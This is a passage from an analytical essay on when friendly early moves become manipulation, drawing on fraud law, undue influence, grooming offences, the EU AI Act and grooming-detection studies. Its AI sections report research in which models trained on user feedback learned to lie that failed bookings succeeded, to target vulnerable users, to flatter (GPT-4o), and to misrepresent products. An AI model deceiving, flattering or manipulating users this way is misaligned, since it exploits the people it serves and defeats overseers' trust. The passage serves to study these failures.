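The court explained the point with an imaginary supplier who agrees to deliver widgets for five years and intends to deliver good ones. After several good deliveries, production problems arise, and the supplier knowingly ships bad widgets without telling the buyer. The supplier has broken the promise on purpose, but the promise was honest when made. The court also quoted an 1894 Iowa decision, under which someone who buys goods on credit and never means to pay commits fraud by buying, while a buyer who decides not to pay only after the goods are his is merely planning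 to break a contract.

These two buyers closely resemble the planned correspondent and the opportunist. Only one commits fraud, even if both buy the same goods, make the same promise and leave the same bill unpaid. The Second Circuit says courts have required intent at the time of the statement for more than a century, which makes this the clearest legal example of the intention-based answer.

However, some of the court's reasons apply only to contracts. It drew on Oliver Wendell Holmes's theory that a contract is a promise either to perform or to pay damages, and on the idea that some breaches leave society richer. Someone who offers condolences has no similar option to exploit the widow later and compensate her. But the court's main reason was that fraud requires deception, and this applies to Mara's case too, because the opportunist isn't deceiving her at message three.

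The opportunist may well be deceiving her at message twelve, which fits the court's treatment of earlier cases. People who had honestly entered a contract committed fraud when they later submitted false certificates or falsified their billing records to hide that they were breaking it. The fraud was the new falsehood, and it didn't make the original promise fraudulent. Recommending a fund while hiding the commission looks similar.

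In *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary*, a blog post from the week of the decision, Klass accepts that the judges followed the usual rules but thinks the rules are bad. In his view, a company that knows it is breaking its contract should have to tell the other side, especially if they are unlikely to notice soon. He adds that Countrywide was simply cheating, and that precise definitions of fraud can let cheats operate safely. Even if he is right, the original promise doesn't become a lie. The company would commit a later wrong by not speaking up, much as the correspondent wrongs Mara by not telling her about a plan adopted after message six. The appeals court left open how far silence can be fraud when someone has a duty to disclose.

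The same federal fraud statutes come close to the plan-based answer. They punish "the scheme, not its success", as the court puts it, quoting an earlier case, so nobody has to have relied on a falsehood or lost money. The mail or electronic communications must be used to further the scheme, but the message doesn't have to contain anything false. If the planned correspondent meant from the start to deceive Mara about the fund, the sentence about the two cups might meet this requirement, in the abandoned case too. The sentence itself still wouldn't be a fraud, because the offence is the scheme and the message only has to further it. The breadth of this requirement also isn't much of a guide to what fraud is, because Congress needed some link to the mail or to interstate communication to bring such schemes under federal law.

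### What a later act can prove

People seldom announce their intentions, so courts often have to infer them from conduct. In 1896 a Massachusetts court heard a case in which an owner's servant had hired a boy to bring home a newly bought horse. On the way, the boy met some men with a wagon, who gave him a lift and offered to deliver the horse. They paid him what he would have earned, and he left the horse with them, but they kept it. To convict them of larceny, the prosecution had to show that they already meant to keep the horse when the boy handed it over, and the only evidence was what they did shortly afterwards.

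In *Commonwealth v. Rubin*, Holmes upheld the conviction. He thought the trespass rule had begun as a crude rule of evidence, at a time when such rules were few, and had then "ossified" into what looked like a rule about trespass. The sensible idea behind it was that later conduct is some evidence of earlier intent. The men had kept the horse so soon after receiving it that it was natural to infer they had intended to do so when they received it.

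Ayres and Klass take a similar position on promises. Breaking a promise is relevant to what the speaker originally intended, but it never settles the matter, because the speaker may have had a change of heart. They list other evidence that can help:

- little time passed, or nothing changed, between the promise and the breach
- the speaker did nothing to prepare to keep the promise
- the speaker knew from the start that keeping it would be impossible
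- the speaker told other lies that suggest a scheme
- the speaker has broken similar promises before without an excuse

One decision quoted in the Countrywide case is stricter, holding that a later breach may be consistent with deceptive intent but isn't in itself evidence of it. This seems too strong. People who never meant to pay are less likely to pay than people who did mean to, so a failure to pay must make the dishonest explanation at least slightly more probable. How much more depends on how often honest people fail to pay.

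By the same reasoning, the request in message twelve makes it more likely that Mara was dealing with a schemer from the start, because most people who comfort a widow never try to sell her anything. But it doesn't help her tell the planned case from the opportunist case, because the request arrives in both. She needs evidence that would be more common in one than in the other. A commission agreement dated before message one would help, although someone who sells funds for a living might have signed one and still have written out of kindness. Similar letters to nine other widows would be stronger evidence.

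The eleven kind messages are ambiguous too. Ayres and Klass observe that partly keeping a promise may show sincerity, but a few small steps may also be a way of stringing the other person along.

Courts also decide how much doubt to tolerate. For the crime of making a false promise, Ayres and Klass want prosecutors to prove the intention not to perform to a "moral certainty", which they regard as stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt. They fear that a lower standard would deter honest people from making promises. Under their standard, many correspondents who planned the exploitation from the start would be acquitted for lack of evidence, and those acquittals wouldn't show that message three was sincere.

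Ayres and Klass also suggest that, unless the context indicates otherwise, a promise should imply at least a fifty-percent chance that the speaker will keep it. A speaker who sincerely intends to keep a promise but will probably fail would then have said something false without lying. They would make careless speakers of this kind pay compensation and reserve fraud for those who know that what they imply is false, or who don't care whether it is. The weak-willed correspondent means only to comfort Mara, but he has twice ended up selling to people he comforted. If he assured her that he would never ask her for anything, he might be liable on this basis even though his comfort was sincere.

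### Offences that come before the harm

Legislatures can criminalise conduct before it leads to harm. Section 15 of the UK's Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales, covers meeting a child after grooming. The adult must have met or communicated with the child at least once before. The offence is then complete, even if no abuse takes place, when the adult meets the child or arranges to, or when either of them sets out to meet the other. The adult must intend to commit a sexual offence at or after the meeting. The child must be under 16, and the adult must not reasonably believe that the child is 16 or over.

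Parliament originally required contact on at least two earlier occasions, but in 2015 it reduced this to one. The earlier contact doesn't have to be sexual and can look as innocent as Mara's first eleven messages.

The section 15 offence consists of a sequence whose opening may be harmless, and the adult needs the criminal intention only at the later stage. Someone who befriended a child innocently and formed the intention on the day of the journey commits the offence. Befriending a child for that purpose isn't enough under section 15 if the adult gave up before arranging anything. The offence therefore resembles the plan-based answer but doesn't follow it, since it treats planners and opportunists alike and leaves out the equivalent of the abandoned case.

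A separate offence, section 15A, covers adults who communicate with a child under 16 for sexual gratification. It requires no meeting or journey, so the message itself can be the crime. But the message must be sexual or meant to encourage the child to send a sexual one, so ordinary friendliness isn't enough for this offence either, however bad the motive.

There are good reasons to start the offence at the arrangement or the journey, whether or not the manipulation began with the first message. Police need to be able to step in before a child is hurt, and a train ticket or an agreed meeting place gives a jury firmer evidence than a kind message does. An offence of being friendly for a bad reason would also expose many innocent adults to suspicion, since grooming can be hard to recognise while it is happening. The offence's starting point therefore doesn't show that Parliament thought the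 friendly messages harmless.

### Trust that someone won honestly

In a civil court, Mara's lawyer might not need to prove a plan. Under the English doctrine of *undue influence*, a court can set aside a transaction if one person obtained another's consent by abusing influence over them. *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001) restated the doctrine in eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still lists it among the most prominent cases on the subject.

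Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, described two kinds of undue influence. The first is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. In the second, one person has acquired influence over another and then takes unfair advantage of it. This can happen without any act of persuasion, because someone who trusts another person enough may agree to whatever that person suggests.

The claimant usually has to prove that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court can then infer undue influence unless the other person explains the transaction satisfactorily. Trust alone isn't enough. If it were, the law would presume that every child's birthday present to a parent resulted from abuse. Lord Nicholls quoted an 1887 judgment about gifts too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives.

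Mara has a fair chance under this test. She has told the correspondent that worry about her savings keeps her awake, and at the correspondent's suggestion she moves them into a fund that pays the correspondent. A court might well ask for an explanation. "I really was sorry about Daniel" wouldn't explain the transfer, because the complaint is about how the correspondent used her trust, not how that trust arose. The court would therefore treat the planned and opportunist cases alike.

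Unlike the visitor under the rule of 1610, the correspondent gets a chance to answer. For a few relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law conclusively presumes that one person had influence over the other, but not that the person abused it. The client must still point to a transaction that needs explaining before the solicitor has to justify it.

The doctrine also doesn't strictly require a claimant to show that the transaction was bad for her, so a rise in the value of the fund wouldn't automatically defeat Mara's claim. And someone can understand a transaction completely, after taking outside advice, and still be acting under another person's influence. Calling a solicitor before the transfer might help Mara, but it wouldn't necessarily make her decision free.

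The doctrine comes closest to the effect-based answer, since the court looks at how dependent Mara had become and what she then did. But it attaches the wrong to the transaction, not to the messages that made her dependent. In the abandoned case there is no claim, because there is no transaction to set aside. The handover case fits badly because Mara trusted the friend, not the stranger. Bingham and colleagues do, however, leave room for claims by vulnerable people exploited outside such a relationship of trust. Since the doctrine exists to decide whether a transaction should stand, a judge can give Mara her money back without judging message three.

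### "Objective" or "effect"

The European Union has tried to cover both intention and effect in its AI Act. Two of the practices prohibited by Article 5 concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

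Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same objective-or-effect test and the same condition about significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 read "purposefully" in the first of these broadly enough that it can cover the trained case, where nobody may have wanted the model to befriend widows for money. They say that a system can fall under the prohibition even if no human meant it to manipulate anyone, for example because it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or because its training rewarded them. They make an allowance for providers whose system manipulates people only incidentally and who have taken suitable precautions. The Act's preamble adds that nobody has to have intended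 the significant harm.

The preamble also covers harm that accumulates over time, and the guidelines list cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant. A regulator can therefore consider all twelve messages together, without finding anything wrong with the fifth. Likely harm is enough, so if the same model had regularly gone on to sell bad funds to other people it comforted, a regulator wouldn't have to wait for Mara's message twelve.

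These provisions prohibit placing such a system on the market as well as using it, so the company's wrong may begin when it releases the model, before the model has written to Mara. None of the other rules allow that date. But the date of release doesn't settle whether message three was manipulative when the model wrote it.

Mara's grief may not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because according to the guidelines, loneliness and similar troubles that can happen to anyone aren't a specific social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) might still cover her because of her age, if she is old enough, and Article 5(1)(a) may protect people who suffer from such troubles.

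The EU accepts either an objective or an effect, so it did not have to choose between two answers that philosophers keep apart. This suits regulators, who may have a company's sales figures but no record of what anyone intended, or the reverse. The requirement of significant harm is also practical, because regulators can't pursue every small deception. So a chatbot that used the same eleven messages to comfort Mara for weeks in order to sell her an overpriced kettle would probably be within the law.

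## What if the speaker is a language model?

If Mara's correspondent is a chatbot, we have to decide whose intention to look for before we can apply the intention-based answer. The model wrote the messages, a developer trained the model, and an operator, the business that offers it to customers, may have added instructions.

Sometimes the operator's intention is enough to make the move manipulative. If the operator instructs the model to befriend bereaved customers and bring up the fund once they trust it, this is the planned case, with the operator as the planner. The model's internal states then matter about as little as the thoughts of a ghostwriter who doesn't know what the letters are for.

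A court has reasoned in a similar way about a trading program. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades at roughly 250 times the going rate. A fault at the exchange had left the market without data, so B2C2's program used a price that its programmer had set nine months earlier for an empty market. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing it. The exchange lost because nobody could establish that the programmer had designed the program to exploit mistaken traders.

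In the trained case, the developer rewarded sales, and the model learned through training to offer condolences that no programmer had written or planned. Ashton also defines *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that someone regards as almost certain. A developer who was almost certain that the reward would teach the model to exploit lonely people would obliquely intend that result, even without wanting it, while one who never thought about it would be careless at most.

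That can change once somebody looks at the sales figures. Suppose the operator's analysts notice that bereaved customers buy more when conversations open with sympathy, and the operator keeps the model for that reason. From then on, the operator has a purpose for messages like message five. As with a plan adopted after message six, that purpose doesn't extend back to earlier conversations.

### Incentive and intent

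*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for cases in which no human meant the system to manipulate anyone. Its four parts are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

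One can draw an incentive as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the trained case, arrows run from the comfort to Mara's trust, from her trust to the sale, and from the sale to the reward. Since the model can affect its reward through her trust, it has an incentive to influence her trust.

A model with an incentive to manipulate people may not act on it, because training may be too short or the model may never try the behaviour that would be rewarded. Models can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for example by imitating manipulative characters in the novels they were trained on.

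Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent for manipulation and with leaving it out. If intent isn't required, a model that was trying things at random during training would count as manipulating someone if it happened to send one covert, harmful message that worked. But requiring intent means having to measure it, and researchers don't agree how. Even when a model's planning results in influence over a person, it might not look like planning to influence anyone. They insist that the model's designers remain responsible for making it safe, whatever we conclude about the model.

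### Would the comfort stop if there were nothing to sell?

One way to test what comfort is for is to remove the request and see whether the comfort continues. Suppose that a speaker loses 1 point by comforting Mara, gains 100 points if a request succeeds, and raises the chance of success from 5% to 30% by comforting her first. Comforting her before asking then gains the speaker 29 points on average (30% of 100, minus 1), while asking without comforting her gains 5. If the fund closes to new investors, the request can no longer succeed, so comforting her loses 1 point and doing nothing loses none. This speaker then stops comforting her, which shows that the comfort was for the sake of the request.

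Now take a speaker who also values comforting Mara at 3.

| Speaker | Request available: comfort / no comfort | No request available: comfort / no comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Values only the sale | 29 / 5 | −1 / 0 |
| Also values comforting Mara at 3 | 32 / 5 | 2 / 0 |

This speaker comforts her whether or not the request is available, and so passes the test. When the request is available, comforting her is better by 27, and 25 of that comes from the sale. The test misses the mixed motive because it removes only one of the two motives, and either would be enough by itself.

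Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss a version of this problem in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Louis wants to kill both Rufus and Sibella, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. He would still plant it if it couldn't affect Rufus, or if it couldn't affect Sibella, so the simple test implies that he intends to kill neither.

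Their own definition supposes that certain outcomes will be as the action would have made them, whatever the agent does, and asks whether some alternative would then be at least as good. It can hold several outcomes fixed together, provided that no smaller set would do. We can apply this to the speaker with two motives:

- If the chance of a sale is 30% regardless, comforting Mara is still better, by 32 to 30.
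- If the speaker gets the 3 for her comfort regardless, comforting her is still better, by 32 to 8.
- If both are fixed, not comforting her is better, by 33 to 32, because it saves the effort.

It takes both outcomes to remove the reason for comforting her, so the speaker intends both.

This repair can fail when one outcome causes the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies to get good grades and a job, either of which would be reason enough to study. Good grades lead to the job, so holding the grades fixed also fixes the job, and the definition implies that she intends only the grades. Mara's case may well work like this, since she trusts the correspondent because she feels comforted. Holding her comfort fixed would then also fix the 30% chance of a sale, and the definition would imply that the speaker does not intend the sale.

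The remedy is a finer description of the case that separates Mara's relief from the speaker's satisfaction at having helped. Under that description, the sale counts as intended again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on how the case is modeled. This dependence makes the definition less useful as an impartial test, because people who disagree about the speaker may also disagree about how to describe the case.

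Ashton instead takes a definition of intent from criminal law. A speaker directly intends a result if other actions were available, the speaker could observe the result and foresaw that the action could cause it, and the speaker aimed at it. If the aim is unclear, it is enough that another action was less likely to cause the result. This alternative to proving aim seems too broad for early moves, since an honest friend may foresee that kindness makes people more willing to do favours. Ashton's rule about means is too narrow here because it covers only intermediate results that are necessary for the final one, and the speaker in the example has a 5% chance of success without winning Mara's trust.

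Ashton also says that intent must exist at the time of the act and can't depend on success, which gives the right result in the abandoned case. Another category, *ulterior intent*, covers a commitment to do something later if the occasion arises, such as asking for Mara's savings if she turns out to have any. Ashton thinks this might be easier to establish for an algorithm than for a person. Investigators could replay Mara's first eleven messages to the model a thousand times, add a remark about savings, and count how often it asks for them.

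Researchers can also look for intentions by changing a model's situation. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-4 in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that the first answer was meant to get an ambulance called.

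But another of their examples shows how this method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the method implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make C-4. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Similarly, Mara's chatbot might write differently if we told it that the fund had closed, because the conversation would then look like one about investments.

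The opposite error is also possible. A model that learned to comfort people because comfort led to sales might keep comforting them when it had nothing to sell, just as people keep habits that no longer serve a purpose. It would then pass the test, even though sales explain why it comforts people.

### Comfort that training selected

Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping is their function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On this view, if training favoured comforting openings because they led to exploitative sales, the function of message five is to enable exploitation. The model doesn't need to represent Mara's savings or anything else about the future.

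This would take the place of a plan in the plan-based answer. The correspondent who had a plan wrote message five to get Mara into the fund, and the trained model wrote it because similar messages had led to sales.

One objection is that the view would also count sincere people as manipulative. Human sympathy may have evolved partly because sympathetic people got help from others, but that doesn't make a sympathetic friend manipulative. Similarly, a shop might dismiss every assistant whose manner doesn't help sales. The assistants who remain may be sincerely friendly, even though the shop keeps them because friendliness sells. It seems fairer to complain about the shop than about the assistants.

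Another objection is that training can strengthen a habit without favouring it for its effects. Perhaps longer messages sold more, and the comfort just made them longer. The model may also have learned to console people from ordinary human writing, before anyone rewarded it for sales. And if two models were identical, but one was produced by training and the other by chance, only the trained model's comfort would have this function, though both would treat Mara the same way.

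I think the objection about the shop is right about blame and character. A history of selection doesn't show that the model has a bad attitude towards Mara, and in Todd's terms the model may have manipulated her without being manipulative. But the history explains why the model comforted her, which is much of what she would want to know. It also gives the developer a reason to change the training, whether or not the model intends anything.

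Evidence for such a function would have to come from the training run. Researchers could save copies of the model during training and check whether it comforted customers more often as the reward for sales took effect. They would also need a comparison run with the same conversations, in which the reward didn't depend on whether comfort led to a sale. If comforting increased just as much in that run, sales wouldn't explain the increase. The evidence would be even stronger if the model learned to comfort only the kinds of customers who buy more when comforted.

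### What models have learned from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came close to providing this last kind of evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved almost entirely well at the start, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users treated the model as a therapist and talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, and it learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character and treated the rest properly.

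In another setting, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, which earned good ratings because they couldn't see the error. When the researchers used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped. Instead, the model began steering people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Since another behaviour replaced the lie when the filter blocked it, the ratings seem to explain what the model learned.

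These conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly further. The experiments therefore show that feedback can teach a model to exploit particular people, but they don't show that it can teach a model to lead up to this through a long, innocent-looking conversation.

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on sycophancy*, also from OpenAI, added that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that its several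 changes had together weakened its main reward signal, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to sell products. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, twenty simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. When Llama also learned to predict the customers' comments, its pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human judges preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

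The results for the other model, Qwen, show the risk of inferring a behavior's function from such figures. After training on the winning pitches alone, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of pitches, up from 0.91%, but it beat its untrained version only 50.08% of the time. Misrepresentation rose by more than half while sales hardly changed, so it is hard to say that the model misrepresented products because doing so sold them. The experiment also used single pitches, so there were no earlier moves to exploit.

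More recent work does reward results that depend on earlier steps. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), the seller had several products and many buyers. General-purpose models tended to accept an early deal, even when a better buyer might have come along. A 30-billion-parameter model rewarded for the seller's total gain learned to find out how much buyers valued the products and to match products to buyers accordingly, though the reward didn't specify this method. Finding out what a buyer will pay differs from comforting her, but both moves benefit the speaker only later.

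### Do models plan ahead?

Training can produce such moves without the model planning them, so whether the model intends them is a separate question. The clearest evidence that models sometimes plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had activated representations of words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

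So a model can choose words to set up a word it hasn't yet written. A rhyme is only a few words away, though, and Mara's request is eleven messages away. A chatbot without private notes also has to work out each message from the conversation so far, so it has to form any plan again each time. But a model with stable dispositions might reach the same plan at every message, and so could pursue it much as a person does by remembering an intention.

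Reading what a model writes privately before it answers doesn't settle whether it is being strategic either. Williams and colleagues found that their model's private reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though the reasoning often showed that the model was willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models trained to negotiate wrote less overall but sent longer messages to the other side. They rejected more offers and stated their limits firmly but politely. Their tactics improved while their written reasoning shrank, so a lack of written scheming is weak evidence that a model isn't being strategic.

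In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how manipulation develops during a conversation. They tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as giving emotional support or advising on a purchase, with GPT-4o playing the user. Each conversation had four turns, and another copy of GPT-4o scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

The strategies tended to appear at different times. Models blurred concepts and endorsed users' mistakes mostly in early turns. They made false promises, claimed fake authority and invented facts most often in the middle turns. They encouraged dependency and used emotional blackmail mainly in later turns. Yue and colleagues describe a progression in which models first define the issue, then shape what the user believes, and finally apply emotional pressure.

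This apparent planning is poor evidence that models form such plans by themselves, because the researchers gave every model a hidden goal, described the user's weaknesses to it, and asked it to write down its strategy before each reply. The models may also have turned to emotional pressure only when other methods failed, without having planned to. The pattern combines thousands of conversations, so individual conversations may not have gone through all three stages.

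The scoring rules matter even more for Mara's first eleven messages because they make manipulation depend on intention. One extra sentence of empathy counts as manipulation if the model planned it as a tactic in its private reasoning, so the same sentence could score 0 from one model and 3 from another. A model in the trained case writes down no plan, so it would probably not be marked as manipulative. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.46.

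An operator's instructions can explain much of one model's behaviour but little of another's, which bears on whose intention counts. In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push users towards a particular outcome or make them more dependent, and its average score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70. When they told it to respect users' autonomy, the score fell by 1.41. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

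### Advertisements beside a confidant

Something like the handover case became a practical issue in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. By then, people had been confiding in the service for three years.

OpenAI said that advertising would help it offer the service to people who couldn't pay much. It promised to label ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers. It also said that it would not show users' conversations or sell their data to advertisers, that users could turn off personalisation, and that no ads would appear near sensitive topics such as mental health.

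Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the decision, criticised it in the *New York Times* that February. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She argued that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken them.

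An advertiser's position is close to the handover case, because it had no part in the earlier conversations. OpenAI's position is more like the opportunist's, because it provided the comfort and later found a new way to profit from people's trust. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort in 2024, which suggests that the company had considered it but not decided on it. That is much weaker than the conditional intention of a correspondent who writes to widows only because they might have money. A kind reply from 2024 therefore didn't become manipulative when the ads arrived.

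Hitzig's complaint doesn't require that it did. People who confided in the service under one arrangement can't take back what they told it, even if they know the arrangement has changed. Labels do help, since a user who knows something is an ad can discount it. The rule about sensitive topics would keep ads out of a conversation about her grief. It would protect her less if the service remembered that conversation and used it to choose an ad when she asked about kitchen tables a month later.

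The promise that ads won't influence answers matters most for the comforting replies. If a company rewarded its next model for advertising revenue, and training reinforced consoling people because it led them to click on ads, the handover case would become the trained case. Users might not notice the change, because the condolences could be worded exactly as before.

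## How much can be told from the early moves alone?

Nobody could tell Mara's five correspondents apart by their first eleven messages, because those messages are identical in the example. Real schemers may write things that a sincere friend wouldn't. Experiments can test how often they do and whether anyone notices. Researchers have studied these questions most directly in *grooming*, where an adult wins the trust of a child, and often of the child's family, to commit sexual abuse without being found out.

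### A coach called John

Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave each of 526 students one of six versions of a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In two versions, John did things that abusers often do before the abuse, such as hugging the players and always offering Robbie a lift home. Two more versions had the same text plus a final paragraph about John's conviction for molesting 20 children, including Robbie. In the last two, John behaved unremarkably and gave the players high-fives instead of hugs. In one version of each pair, John was also Robbie's uncle, which made no significant difference.

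The students rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that John was a child molester. The researchers told those who had read about the conviction to ignore it and give the estimate they would have made without it. The average rating was 17 without the grooming behaviour, 31 with it, and 61 among students who knew about the conviction.

So the students picked up something from John's behaviour, but it raised the average by only 14 points, to 31, which is still nearer to "definitely not true" than to "definitely true". The students were supposed to disregard the conviction, but knowing about it raised the average by another 30 points. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. In a pioneering 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff had students read about an obscure nineteenth-century conflict. Those who learned how it ended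 rated that ending as more probable than those who didn't.

It is reasonable to think John more likely to be an abuser once a court has convicted him, but it is a mistake to assume that we would have thought so without the conviction.

Students who had read about John's conviction were also more likely to call something he did inappropriate, though the text was otherwise the same. When John was Robbie's uncle, 69% of them did so, compared with 45% of students who hadn't read about the conviction. When he wasn't a relative, the figures were 81% and 59%. Students most often mentioned that Robbie sat on John's lap and that John went with children to the bathroom. They mentioned John's kindness and charm less often.

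In *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (2016), Winters and Jeglic then tested different kinds of behaviour separately on 393 students. One version of the story had no grooming behaviour, one had every kind, and each of the other four had a single kind, such as building trust by giving Robbie special attention. The average rating was 13.0 with no grooming behaviour, 13.8 when John only built trust, and 17.3 with every kind. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant.

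Each version had only 57 to 73 readers, and their answers varied widely, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also changed the story so that Robbie no longer sat on John's lap or got lifts home, which may be why recognition disappeared. The figure of 13.8 is the most relevant to Mara, because building trust is the part of grooming most like an early move. Building trust on its own hardly changed what readers thought of John.

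Later studies have also found hindsight bias. Spenard and Cash (2022) repeated the first experiment with 156 students and found both the bias and some ability to recognise grooming. Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022), in *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, studied adults eligible for jury service. In their first study, 371 people rated five interactions between an adult and children, in foresight and in hindsight. The ratings doubled in hindsight, even among people trained to identify possible abuse. In a second study, which randomly assigned 159 people to know the outcome or not, ratings also doubled with hindsight.

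Readers' judgements also depend on who the adult and child are. Spenard and Cash (2022), in *Detecting Grooming Behaviors in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse*, found that people were more likely to call a man's behaviour grooming when the child was a girl than when it was a boy. In related work, Cash and Spenard found that people were less likely to recognise dangerous behaviour towards a boy when they read that the man was straight. Such readers rely partly on their ideas of what abusers are like, so they will miss some abusers and suspect some innocent people.

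In *Psychological Barriers to the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse*, Scurich and Dietz attribute the difficulty of foreseeing abuse to *halo effects*, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's view of everything else about them. If they are right, a schemer's kindness both wins trust and makes later warning signs look innocent, so eleven kind messages would lead Mara to read the twelfth more charitably.

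### What people remember

Stories written by researchers can't show how real abusers differ from other adults. *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors* (Jeglic, Winters and Johnson, 2022) compared the memories of 411 adults who had experienced sexual abuse as children with those of 502 who hadn't. The first group described the abuser. The second described the man they had the most contact with before they were 18, either in the family, outside it, or in a role such as coach or teacher. Both groups went through the same list of 42 items.

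| What people reported | Abused as children | Not abused |
|---|---|---|
| He was charming, nice or likable | 72% | 75% |
| He had a good reputation or insider status | 21% | 30% |
| He paid them compliments | 51% | 40% |
| He was affectionate or loving | 55% | 39% |
| He gave them attention | 58% | 30% |
| He used inappropriate sexual language | 36% | 9% |
| He separated them from peers and family | 29% | 2% |

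Charm didn't distinguish the abusers from the other men, and a good reputation was more common among the other men. Attention and affection were more common among abusers, but many children get both from adults who never harm them. Separating a child from peers and family is a much better warning sign because so few of the other men did it. Its absence is not very reassuring, though, since about 70% of the people who had suffered abuse didn't report being separated in this way.

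The researchers also counted how many of ten trust-building behaviours each person reported. People who had experienced abuse reported an average of 4.1 and the rest 3.1, an effect size of 0.18 (the researchers treat 0.1 as small and 0.5 as large). For ten kinds of *desensitisation*, meaning behaviour that gets a child used to touch or sexual content, the averages were 3.2 and 0.4, an effect size of 0.63. Some of this second difference results from how desensitisation was defined, because the list includes increasingly sexual touching, which is hard to separate from the abuse itself.

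Jeglic and colleagues quote a 2006 review in which Craven, Brown and Gilchrist wrote of grooming and innocent behaviour that "the only difference may be the motivation". This claim fits the figures for charm much better than those for isolation or sexual talk.

The participants, who were 33 or 34 on average, were recalling their childhoods. Those who had been abused knew how the relationship had turned out, and the questions reminded them of it. Both groups got similar questions about trust, but the abused group's version called the man "the individual who abused you". On desensitisation, the abused group was asked what he might have done to get them used to touch or sexual content before the abuse, while the other group was asked only how the adult had talked with them or touched them. Someone answering the first question might well include a hug that someone answering the second wouldn't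 think to mention.

Hindsight may therefore have made some differences look larger than they were. It could also have hidden a difference in charm, since people may be reluctant to describe a man who abused them as likable, even if they liked him at the time.

Not all of these warning signs apply to adults. Sexual talk with a child breaks a rule that nearly everyone accepts, but two adults who are courting may talk about sex without either scheming. Isolation is a more useful sign among adults, but nothing in Mara's first eleven messages cuts her off from anyone.

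### A week of friendly messages

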